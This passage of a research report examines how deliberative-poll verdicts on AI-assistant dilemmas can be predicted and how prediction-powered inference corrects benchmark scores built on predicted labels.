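When too few people's rankings fit a shared ordering of the options, there may be no majority verdict to predict. For example, one majority could prefer helping to requiring a court order, another could prefer requiring a court order to refusing, and a third could prefer refusing to helping. This problem is more likely in a survey on an obscure issue than in a deliberation on the same issue.

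Opinion can move even on highly salient issues. In Dallas in 2019, for example, it moved sharply on the minimum wage. Hewitt and colleagues point out that deliberative polls can bring divided parties significantly closer on complex policy issues, as opposed to issues that mainly symbolise people's identity.

The salience result still suggests caution about the first-majority baseline. Politicians were already promoting the Dallas proposals, whereas hardly anyone has argued about whether an AI assistant should trace a tenant. If opinions on such cases are less settled, the reversal rate in the developer's benchmark could be well above the 3 in 22 seen in Dallas.

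### What people say in the room

*The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) analyzes the discussions in an online deliberative poll from January 2004. Groups of about 16 people met by voice chat for five one-hour sessions on subjects such as Iraq and trade. Software and human coders recorded who was addressing whom in 2,332 statements by 264 participants in 15 groups, and the coders rated how well each statement justified its position. About 89% of statements addressed to a particular person gave some justification, compared with 69% of statements to the whole group.

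Westwood then tested whether justified statements from one participant to another predicted how the listener's opinion changed. On four issues, each such statement from a more liberal participant was associated with a liberal shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative participants were associated with smaller conservative shifts, of 0.06 to 0.10 points, on three of the four issues. Gains in factual knowledge did not predict opinion change.

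These effects are probably overestimated. A participant at the conservative end of a group has more people to their left, so they receive more statements from "more liberal" peers. People at either end of a scale also tend to drift towards the middle when they answer a second time, as the control groups in the Community Forums did. Westwood's model controls for how far each participant started from the group's median, but not for which side they started on, so its estimates of persuasion can include some of this drift.

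Goyal and colleagues allow for the starting point directly in their analysis of a third event, a 2021 deliberation with American colleges called Shaping Our Future. It had 617 participants in 116 small groups and covered eight proposals, including a wealth tax and a national popular vote for president. A language model rated 6,232 statements for support of the proposal (0 to 2), for justification, meaning the use of examples or anecdotes (1 to 5), and for novelty. A regression then related these ratings to the shift in each group's average opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10. Leaving out the terms that made no significant difference, it is

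shift = 1.60 *S* + 0.47 *S* × *J* − 0.46 *O* + a constant for the proposal.

*S* is the average support that people expressed in the room, *J* is the average justification and *O* is the group's average first opinion, each measured from its overall mean. If one room's statements were half a point more supportive than another's, the model predicts a shift 0.8 points more favourable. If they were also one point better justified than average, the difference grows to about 1.0 point, which could easily decide a close item. Novelty had no detectable effect.

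To check whether people were simply voicing changes of mind that the briefing had already caused, Goyal and colleagues repeated the analysis using only participants who said nothing about a proposal. These participants still shifted by 1.19 points for each point of support that others expressed. This makes it more likely that the discussion changed people's views, but the silent participants had read the briefing too, and the researchers do not claim to have shown a cause.

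The two studies define justification differently but both link it with opinion change, which makes the finding more convincing. Their evidence on the role of information is less clear. New Haven participants learned more about revenue sharing, the issue on which their opinions moved most, but learning made no difference in Westwood's data. Westwood points out that most deliberative polls cover obscure policy questions, while his covered the biggest national issues of the year. New facts may move opinion mainly on issues that people know little about, but neither study tests this.

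### What a predictor can know beforehand

| Feature | What the studies found | Can the developer know it before a discussion? |
|---|---|---|
| The group's first opinion | Groups that start out more favourable tend to shift less in that direction | Yes, from a survey |
| Salience | Opinion moved further on the less salient issue | Yes, roughly, from news coverage |
| How much people already know | Participants knew less about the issue on which opinion moved further | Yes, from a short quiz |
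| Which side speaks up more | The strongest predictor of a group's shift | Only roughly, from first opinions |
| How well people justify their views | It strengthens the effect of expressed support | No |

The regression explained only 53% of the variation in shifts, even though it included everything in the table except salience and knowledge, plus the number of statements and their novelty. It was also done with the whole transcript available, which a predictor for the benchmark does not have.

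Chance differences in who is in the room affect a verdict less when it is averaged over many rooms. Suppose these differences make the average shift on one item vary between rooms with a standard deviation of 1 point. A verdict from one room carries all of that variation, while the average of 60 rooms has a standard error of 1/√60, or about 0.13 points, because the effects of persuasive speakers on different sides mostly cancel out. A developer can therefore make verdicts more predictable by giving each item to many small groups instead of one.

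Averaging across rooms doesn't remove effects that all the rooms share, such as an argument that someone thinks of in nearly every room. In Shaping Our Future, the model's constants for the eight proposals differed by up to 1.3 points, even after accounting for first opinions and what people said. A good predictor has to learn such differences from the wording of the items, but eight proposals are far too few for that.

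### Items on which people are evenly split

Items on which opinion is close to 50–50 are hard for every method, partly because panels often disagree on them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) shows how language models behave as agreement among people falls. It uses 1,618 moral dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit community where users ask whether they behaved badly, with about 32 commenters' judgments on each. These judgments were not deliberated verdicts, since each commenter replied only to the original post.

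The researchers asked ten models for as many judgments per dilemma as there were human ones, then compared the models' share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. The two shares were close when at least 90% of people agreed. The gap grew as agreement fell. It reached about 30 percentage points for a panel of models, and 34 for OpenAI's GPT models, on dilemmas where people were almost evenly split. The models often gave one dominant answer to these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

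Part of this pattern comes from how the error is calculated. A model that always gives the majority's answer is 5 points off when 95% of people agree and 45 points off when 55% do, even though it picks the majority side both times. The gap therefore shows that the models are overconfident on divided dilemmas, but it doesn't measure how often they pick the wrong side. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

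Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by giving the models sets of values to reason from, sampled from those that commenters had mentioned on similar topics. On the low-consensus dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. However, a forecast of 50% for every dilemma would also be about 5 points off on average if the larger side has between 50% and 60%. The method helps flag dilemmas on which people are divided, but it may not help predict a yes-or-no label. The values also came from comments in the dataset used for testing, so the gain on new dilemmas could be smaller.

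### Other subjects, other people and later years

Nobody seems to have trained a predictor on deliberated verdicts about some subjects and tested it on others. The polls suggest the results would vary. A predictor trained on the 2023 Community Forum, where disagreement fell on 91% of items, would have predicted much more convergence in 2022 than occurred. The two events differed in countries and year as well as subject, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of subject.

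Westwood's data do not have that problem because the same people discussed every item, but their opinions still did not all shift in the same direction. Participants became more liberal on whether free trade creates jobs and more conservative on whether protecting existing jobs matters more than lower prices. A predictor that had learned from the first question that deliberation makes people more liberal on trade would have been wrong about the second.

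The make-up of the group can matter too. Westwood's sample had more liberals than conservatives, and he thinks this helps explain why liberal arguments changed more minds. But in New Haven, residents of the city and of the surrounding towns shifted in the same direction and by the same amount, although city residents were over-represented. Some research finds that discussion pushes like-minded groups towards more extreme positions. Jachimowicz and Puppe, in *Deliberation in group decisions*, tested this with a game in which groups of like-minded or mixed participants discussed how to divide money, and found that deliberation made preferences more moderate. This result may not hold for judgements of an AI assistant's behaviour, so a developer who changes the mix of participants should test the predictor again.

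Changing the format of deliberation may affect some kinds of verdict more than others. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants prepared for a group discussion in one of three ways. The distance between the most extreme members of a group then shrank by 0.56 points in groups that had prepared with an AI system's guidance and by 0.37 in the control groups. Opinions moved in the same direction in all three conditions. If this holds more widely, a predictor of average opinion would transfer to a new format better than a predictor of consensus.

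Verdicts also become outdated as news coverage makes issues more or less salient and as the facts change. Of the 74 newspaper articles on New Haven's airport, 13 appeared in the last two months before the poll. If revenue sharing had received the same coverage a year later, a second weekend of deliberation might have moved opinion on it much less. In January 2004, Westwood's participants judged whether the results in Iraq would be worth the cost. A group with the same values could have answered differently a few years later.

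The developer could test whether verdicts have aged by putting 20 of the 200 deliberated cases to new panels after a year. With panel agreement of 85%, about three of the 20 verdicts would differ by chance, and seven or more would do so only about 2% of the time. Seven changed verdicts would therefore be good evidence that the old ones had aged, but a sample this small could easily miss a slower drift.

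## How should predicted verdicts be used to score a model?

The developer labels the 2,000 undeliberated cases to find out how often an AI model gives the answer that a panel would give. Suppose a new model's answers match 77% of the predicted verdicts. That figure measures how often the model agrees with the predictor, which can be far from how often it would agree with a panel, so publishing it as the model's score could be misleading.

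### Why agreement with predictions misleads

Take a predictor that is wrong on 15% of yes-or-no cases and a model that is wrong on 26% of them, so that the model's true score is 74%. When both are wrong about a case, they give the same wrong answer, and the answer key counts it as correct. The apparent score is therefore

100% − 15% − 26% + 2 × (share of cases on which both are wrong).

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | Apparent score | True score |
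|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right whenever the predictor is wrong | 0% | 59% | 74% |
| The errors are independent | 3.9% | 67% | 74% |
| The model shares 19 of every 30 predictor errors | 9.5% | 78% | 74% |
| The model shares all the predictor's errors | 15% | 89% | 74% |

Errors in the predicted verdicts lower a model's score if they are independent of the model's own errors, because some of its right answers are marked wrong. Errors that the predictor and the model share raise the score, because the model's wrong answers are marked right. For example, if both overlook the hint that a former tenant is hiding from her landlord, both will say that the assistant should help the landlord, and the model will be marked correct. Shared errors are most likely when the predictor is a language model trained on much the same text as the model being tested. When two models are compared, the one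 more similar to the predictor gets an advantage unrelated to what panels think.

Treating predicted labels as true can mislead an analysis even when most of the labels are correct. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated an analysis that treated labels with 90% accuracy as true. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 40% of the time. They also had a language model label 500 texts for misinformation, with 78% accuracy. The share of misinformation estimated from those labels was 9 percentage points off, and the 95% intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time.

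More predicted verdicts would make this worse. The ordinary 95% interval around the developer's 77% runs from about 75% to 79%. With 20,000 predicted verdicts, the interval would be about a third as wide but still centred on the wrong number.

Researchers often defend machine-made scores by showing that they agree closely with human ones on a small sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to test that defence for language models that grade other models' output. For many measures of agreement, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was at the level usually called "almost perfect". A plausible explanation is that when a grader has little random error, even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant.

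### Correcting the score with the deliberated cases

The 200 deliberated cases have both real and predicted verdicts, so the developer can measure how much the predictor distorts the model's score and subtract the distortion. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out this approach for a wide range of statistics. For a simple average, such as a benchmark score, the formula is

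corrected score = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ).

Here *f* is 1 if the model's answer matches the predicted verdict and 0 if it doesn't, and *y* is the same for the real verdict. The first sum covers the *N* = 2,000 undeliberated cases and the second covers the *n* = 200 deliberated ones. On the 200, the model matches 78% of the predicted verdicts and 74% of the real ones, so the predicted verdicts overstate its score by 4 points. It matches 77% of the predicted verdicts on the undeliberated cases, so its corrected score is 77% + (74% − 78%) = 73%.

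The formula needs no assumption about how the predictor works. If the developer drew the 200 items at random, the distortion among them is, on average, the distortion in the whole benchmark, so even a very inaccurate predictor would give an unbiased score, though a less precise one. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

The predictor must not be trained on the cases used to compute the correction, or the correction will be too small. Egami and colleagues split the cases into random groups and predict each group's verdicts with a model trained on the other groups, as in cross-validation, so every verdict contributes to both training and correction.

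### Why mediocre predictions add little

The standard error of the corrected score is

√(Var(*f* − *y*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*).

If the predictions are 85% accurate, the predictor is wrong on 30 of the 200 cases. The model matches the predicted verdict on 19 of those and the real one on 11, which gives the 4-point difference. The variance of *f* − *y* is 0.15 − 0.04², or about 0.148. Dividing by 200 and adding 0.77 × 0.23 / 2,000 gives a standard error of about 2.9 points. The 200 real verdicts alone would give 74%, with a standard error of 3.1 points, so the 2,000 predictions add almost no precision. If the predictions were 95% accurate, the standard error would fall to 1.8 points.

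A refinement known as PPI++ gives the predictions a weight *λ*:

corrected score = 74% + *λ* × (77% − 78%).

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the predictions. The best weight depends on how strongly *f* and *y* are correlated. The table shows both versions applied to the example, with the 4-point difference held fixed.

| Accuracy of the predictions | Squared correlation of *f* and *y* | Standard error, weight 1 | Standard error, best weight | Deliberated cases needed for the same precision without predictions |
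|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.21 | 3.3 | 2.8 | about 245 |
| 85% | 0.35 | 2.9 | 2.6 | about 295 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 2.4 | 2.2 | about 390 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 1.8 | 1.7 | about 635 |

If predictions are 80% accurate, giving them a weight of 1 makes the score less precise than ignoring them. The best weight prevents this, but the developer has to estimate that weight from the same 200 cases.

The squared correlation is the most useful number in the table. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the squared correlation is roughly the share of human labels that the predictions save when unlabelled cases greatly outnumber labelled ones. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that predictions are worth using if their squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

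At 85% accuracy, the predictions in the example fall short of 0.4. The first-majority baseline is also 85% accurate at the Dallas reversal rate, so a survey of first opinions could supply equally accurate predictions without a trained model. The 88% model from the earlier example would reach about 0.46 and be worth about 340 deliberated cases. Building it would save the developer about 45 more deliberated cases than the survey would, which is about one weekend of deliberation.

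### One correction for each model

The developer will probably want to score many models, and it is tempting to measure the predictor's distortion once and subtract the same 4 points from everyone. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. He studies an older correction from epidemiology. If a model's true score is *θ*, and a language model acting as judge accepts a share *q*₁ of its right answers and rejects a share *q*₀ of its wrong ones, then the share that the judge accepts is

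*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

One can solve this for the true score: *θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1). In the developer's example, the key accepts 137 of the model's 148 right answers and rejects 33 of its 52 wrong ones. With *p* = 77%, the formula gives 72%, close to the other correction. But the denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so errors in the estimated rates have a large effect when the judge is poor.

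Using one model's rates to correct another model's score introduces such a mistake if the judge's rates differ between the two. In Fiedler's test on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, the correction's denominator for one judge was 0.09 on answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Sharing the correction on that subject produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. In simulations with a poor judge and a large gap of this kind, the shared correction was less accurate than no correction. PPI++ with separate labels for each model performed much better.

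The same thing can happen with predicted verdicts, as in this invented comparison.

| | Matches predicted verdicts (2,000 cases) | Matches predicted verdicts (200 cases) | Matches real verdicts (200 cases) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 77% | 78% | 74% | 73% |
| Model B | 70% | 71% | 76% | 75% |

On the predicted key, model A leads model B by 7 points. When each model's score gets its own correction, model B leads by 2 points, which is too little to show that it is better. Applying model A's correction to model B would have given model B a score of 66%.

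The developer has one advantage over the researchers in Fiedler's field, who have to label each model's answers separately to check a judge's grading. A deliberated verdict is about the case itself, so the same 200 verdicts can correct any model's score without another weekend of deliberation.

### Trials with few human labels

Trials of these methods have used labels from individual people, expert coders or an existing answer key rather than deliberated verdicts, but the trials still show what a small set of trusted labels can do.

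Egami and colleagues estimated how common various categories were in sets of about 500 texts, using 100 human labels and a language model's labels for every text. On misinformation, the typical error fell from 5.0 points with the human labels alone to 4.3 with a correction method that used both sets of labels. On toxicity, where the language model was right only 57% of the time, it fell from 5.0 to 4.9. The corrected estimates were nearly unbiased in both cases.

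Gao and colleagues compared translation systems on six datasets from WMT, a long-running series of machine-translation competitions. Combining some human scores with automatic scores for every passage gave unbiased comparisons and needed fewer human scores than human evaluation alone. Testing both systems on the same passages was generally more efficient, because a passage that is hard for both cancels out of the comparison. The number of human scores saved then depends on how well the automatic scores track the *difference* between the two systems. A predictor of verdicts may therefore help a lot in scoring one model but very little in comparing two models of similar quality.

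The corrections become unreliable when there are very few labels. Arawjo's software, evalstats, gives no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and it adjusts the weight *λ* to allow for the error in estimating it. The developer's 200 verdicts are well above that minimum, but a subject area with only ten of them is below it.

### Choosing which cases to deliberate

All of this depends on how the developer chose the 200 cases. The correction applies only to the kind of cases it was measured on, and organisers naturally want to spend an expensive weekend on the cases that people argue about.

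Suppose 440 of the 2,200 cases are close in the first survey, the other 1,760 are clear, and the developer deliberates on 100 of each.

| | Close cases | Clear cases | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 440 | 1,760 | 2,200 |
| Deliberated | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of being deliberated | 22.7% | 5.7% | 9.1% on average |
| Model matches predicted verdicts | 70% | 80% | 78% |
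| Model matches real verdicts | 58% | 78% | 74% |
| Correction | −12 points | −2 points | −4 points |

The correction should weight close cases and the rest by their shares of the benchmark, which gives 0.2 × (−12) + 0.8 × (−2) = −4 points and a score of 73%. An unweighted average of the 200 deliberated cases gives −7 points and a score of 70%, because close cases make up half of that subset but only a fifth of the benchmark. If the developer had deliberated on close cases only, the correction would have been −12 points and the score 65%.

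The method of Egami and colleagues, design-based supervised learning, applies this weighting case by case. Each case gets the value

*g* + (*R*/*π*) × (*y* − *g*),

where *g* is the predicted result, *y* the real one, *R* is 1 if the case went to a panel and 0 if not, and *π* is the probability with which the developer chose it. Dividing by *π* makes each deliberated case stand for the similar cases that no panel discussed. A clear case here counts 17.6 times and a close one 4.4 times. The average of these values is the corrected score.

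The developer must know *π*, the probability that a case reaches a panel, for every case, and no *π* can be zero. Random selection by computer meets both conditions. An organiser who picks "interesting" cases meets neither, because nobody can say what chance a dull case had. If a group of cases had no chance of reaching a panel, no formula can correct for their absence.

As long as each case's probability of going to a panel is known, the developer can set it to make the score more precise. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows that the best probability for each case is proportional to the typical size of the predictor's error on it. If the predictor is wrong on 35% of close cases and 10% of clear ones, a close case should be √0.35/√0.10, or about 1.9, times as likely to reach a panel. That means about 64 close and 136 clear cases, which gives a standard error of about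 2.8 points, compared with 2.9 for a plain random draw. The 100–100 split is no better than the random draw because it leaves too few panels for the clear cases.

The gains can be larger when a predictor's confidence better separates good predictions from bad ones. Zrnic and Candès estimated Americans' approval of the presidential candidates' political messaging after the 2020 election. Their model predicted each person's answer from background data, and they were more likely to survey people whose answers the model was unsure about. This needed around 25% fewer answers than prediction-powered inference with uniform sampling.

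However, a confident mistake by the predictor can badly distort the score. Suppose the rule gives a case a 1% chance of deliberation because the predictor is sure of the verdict, but a panel discusses the case and disagrees. The case then counts 100 times, which moves the score of a 2,200-case benchmark by 4.5 points. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling. An equal mixture would raise the chance to about 5%, and the same mistake would move the score by 0.9 points.

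Choosing the mixture well matters when the predictor has seen few examples. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) trained a model for the same kind of survey on a small dataset, so its uncertainty estimates were poor. Sampling by uncertainty then gave less precise results than sampling uniformly. Their method, which estimates how reliable the uncertainty scores are and moves towards uniform sampling when they are unreliable, did better than both. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) address the same problem by learning which of a family of smooth sampling rules gives the most precise estimate.

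The developer could also update the predictor as verdicts arrive. In one of Zrnic and Candès's experiments, uncertainty-based sampling did worse than uniform sampling when the model was trained on ten examples, but better when the model was retrained after every 100 new answers. The 200 cases would take four or five weekends, so the developer could retrain the predictor after each weekend and use it to choose the next cases. It makes sense to draw the first weekend's cases uniformly at random, since there are no verdicts to learn from yet.

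### A corrected total is not a set of correct labels

The corrected score of 73% does not show which predicted verdicts are wrong. It is an average of case-by-case values, which can't each be read as a judgment of one answer. With a plain random draw, *π* is 200/2,200, or 1/11. If the model matched the predicted verdict on a deliberated case but not the real one, the value for that case is 1 + 11 × (0 − 1) = −10. That value makes sense only in the average, where the case stands for 11 cases.

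Egami and colleagues accordingly say that their method does not cover classifying individual documents. If the developer uses the 2,000 labels to list the model's errors, the list will include many cases where the predictor was wrong instead. A separate score for medical cases needs its own correction, and if only ten of the 200 verdicts are medical, that correction has a standard error of about 12 points.

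Training a model on the predicted labels is even riskier. The model learns from each label separately, so it will learn the predictor's mistakes too. Its score on the predicted key will rise faster than its agreement with panels, and a correction measured before training will be out of date. The developer would need to measure the correction again, preferably on verdicts not used in training.

### Leaving uncertain cases without a label

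A developer who needs individual labels can leave cases unlabelled where the predictor is unsure. If a calibrated predictor is 95% sure of its verdict on 1,600 of the 2,000 cases and 55% sure on the other 400, labelling every case produces about 260 wrong labels, 180 of them among the 400. Labelling only the 1,600 produces about 80.

The drawback is that the shorter key covers easier cases. If a model matches 80% of the 1,600 labels, its match rate on all 2,000 could be anywhere from 64% to 84%, depending on how many of the other 400 it matches. People are likely to disagree most on those 400, and a developer would particularly want to know how the model behaves on them. A score that leaves them out should therefore come with the share of cases it covers, and two models should be compared only on the same cases.

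The uncertain cases can stay in the total, because the correction formula works with any prediction between 0 and 1. If the predictor gives a 55% chance that a panel would say yes, a yes from the model can count as 0.55 of a match. The developer could publish individual labels for the 1,600 and still give a corrected score for everything, as long as some of the uncertain cases went to panels.

Some cases where the predictor is confident also have to go to panels. The case of the landlord who wants to return a deposit closely resembles three earlier ones in which panels agreed to help, so a predictor might be very confident and wrong. If only uncertain cases reach a panel, nobody will discover such errors.

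Small and colleagues propose similar precautions for predicted votes on Polis. An organiser could show a model's predicted totals only for comments it predicts with high confidence, add error margins, or show the real and predicted totals side by side. A benchmark could similarly mark every label as deliberated or predicted and give a probability for each predicted label.

### Whether a prediction can have a panel's authority

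People may accept a panel's verdict both because it is likely to be right and because the panel's members heard the arguments and had to answer one another. The second reason doesn't apply to the predicted verdicts on the 2,000 cases, however accurate they are, because nobody discussed those cases.

Real panels face a version of this objection too. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that if discussion changes the participants' minds, many people who were left out will disagree with the result and will not feel that it represents them. The change of mind that makes the verdict worth having also separates it from everyone else's opinion. When a verdict is predicted, everyone is in the position of those left out, because no one has discussed the item.

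Advocates of deliberative polls reply that a poll's result shows what the whole public would think under good conditions. This reply applies fairly well to predicted verdicts. If a real verdict is valuable as an estimate of that hypothetical judgment, a predicted verdict is another estimate of the same thing, and the only question is how much less accurate it is.

They also reply that organisers can publicise the participants' reasons, so that outsiders can consider them and perhaps come to agree. This works much less well for a predicted verdict. A language model could list reasons, and some might be good, but they would not be the reasons anyone changed their mind.

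A more ambitious option is to have many more people deliberate. In 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy in 104 online groups with an automated moderator, which participants rated at least as highly as human moderators. With cheaper panels, fewer benchmark items would need predicted verdicts, but participants would still have to give as many hours.

Small and colleagues worry more about how routine prediction would affect deliberation than about the standing of a single verdict. They expect accurate vote prediction to create an incentive to drop human participants altogether. That would remove benefits that a list of verdicts doesn't show, such as mutual understanding, a sense of civic power and new leaders. They also fear that people would lose faith in deliberation if simulations designed by a very different population replaced whole groups.

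Much of this objection can be answered for a benchmark score. No panel was ever going to discuss the 2,000 cases, so the predictions mostly replace quick survey answers. The corrected score estimates how often the model would agree with real panels, and it is unbiased because of the 200 real verdicts and how the developer drew them. A critic who thinks predicted verdicts have no authority could therefore still accept the 73%, with its margin of error.

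The method still gives developers the incentive that worries Small and colleagues, which is to replace people with predictions. With predictions that are 85% accurate, about 135 deliberated cases would give the same precision as 200 without predictions, so a developer short of money would have a reason to convene fewer panels. Keeping all 200 and using the predictions to narrow the margin of error would not reduce the part that people play.

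The authority objection applies in full when somebody acts on an individual label, for example by training an assistant to refuse a particular kind of request because a panel was predicted to want that. A developer could let anyone who disputes a predicted verdict ask for a real deliberation on that case. The resulting verdicts would replace the predicted labels, but they should not be used in the correction, because disputed cases are not a random sample and nobody knows how likely a given case was to be disputed.
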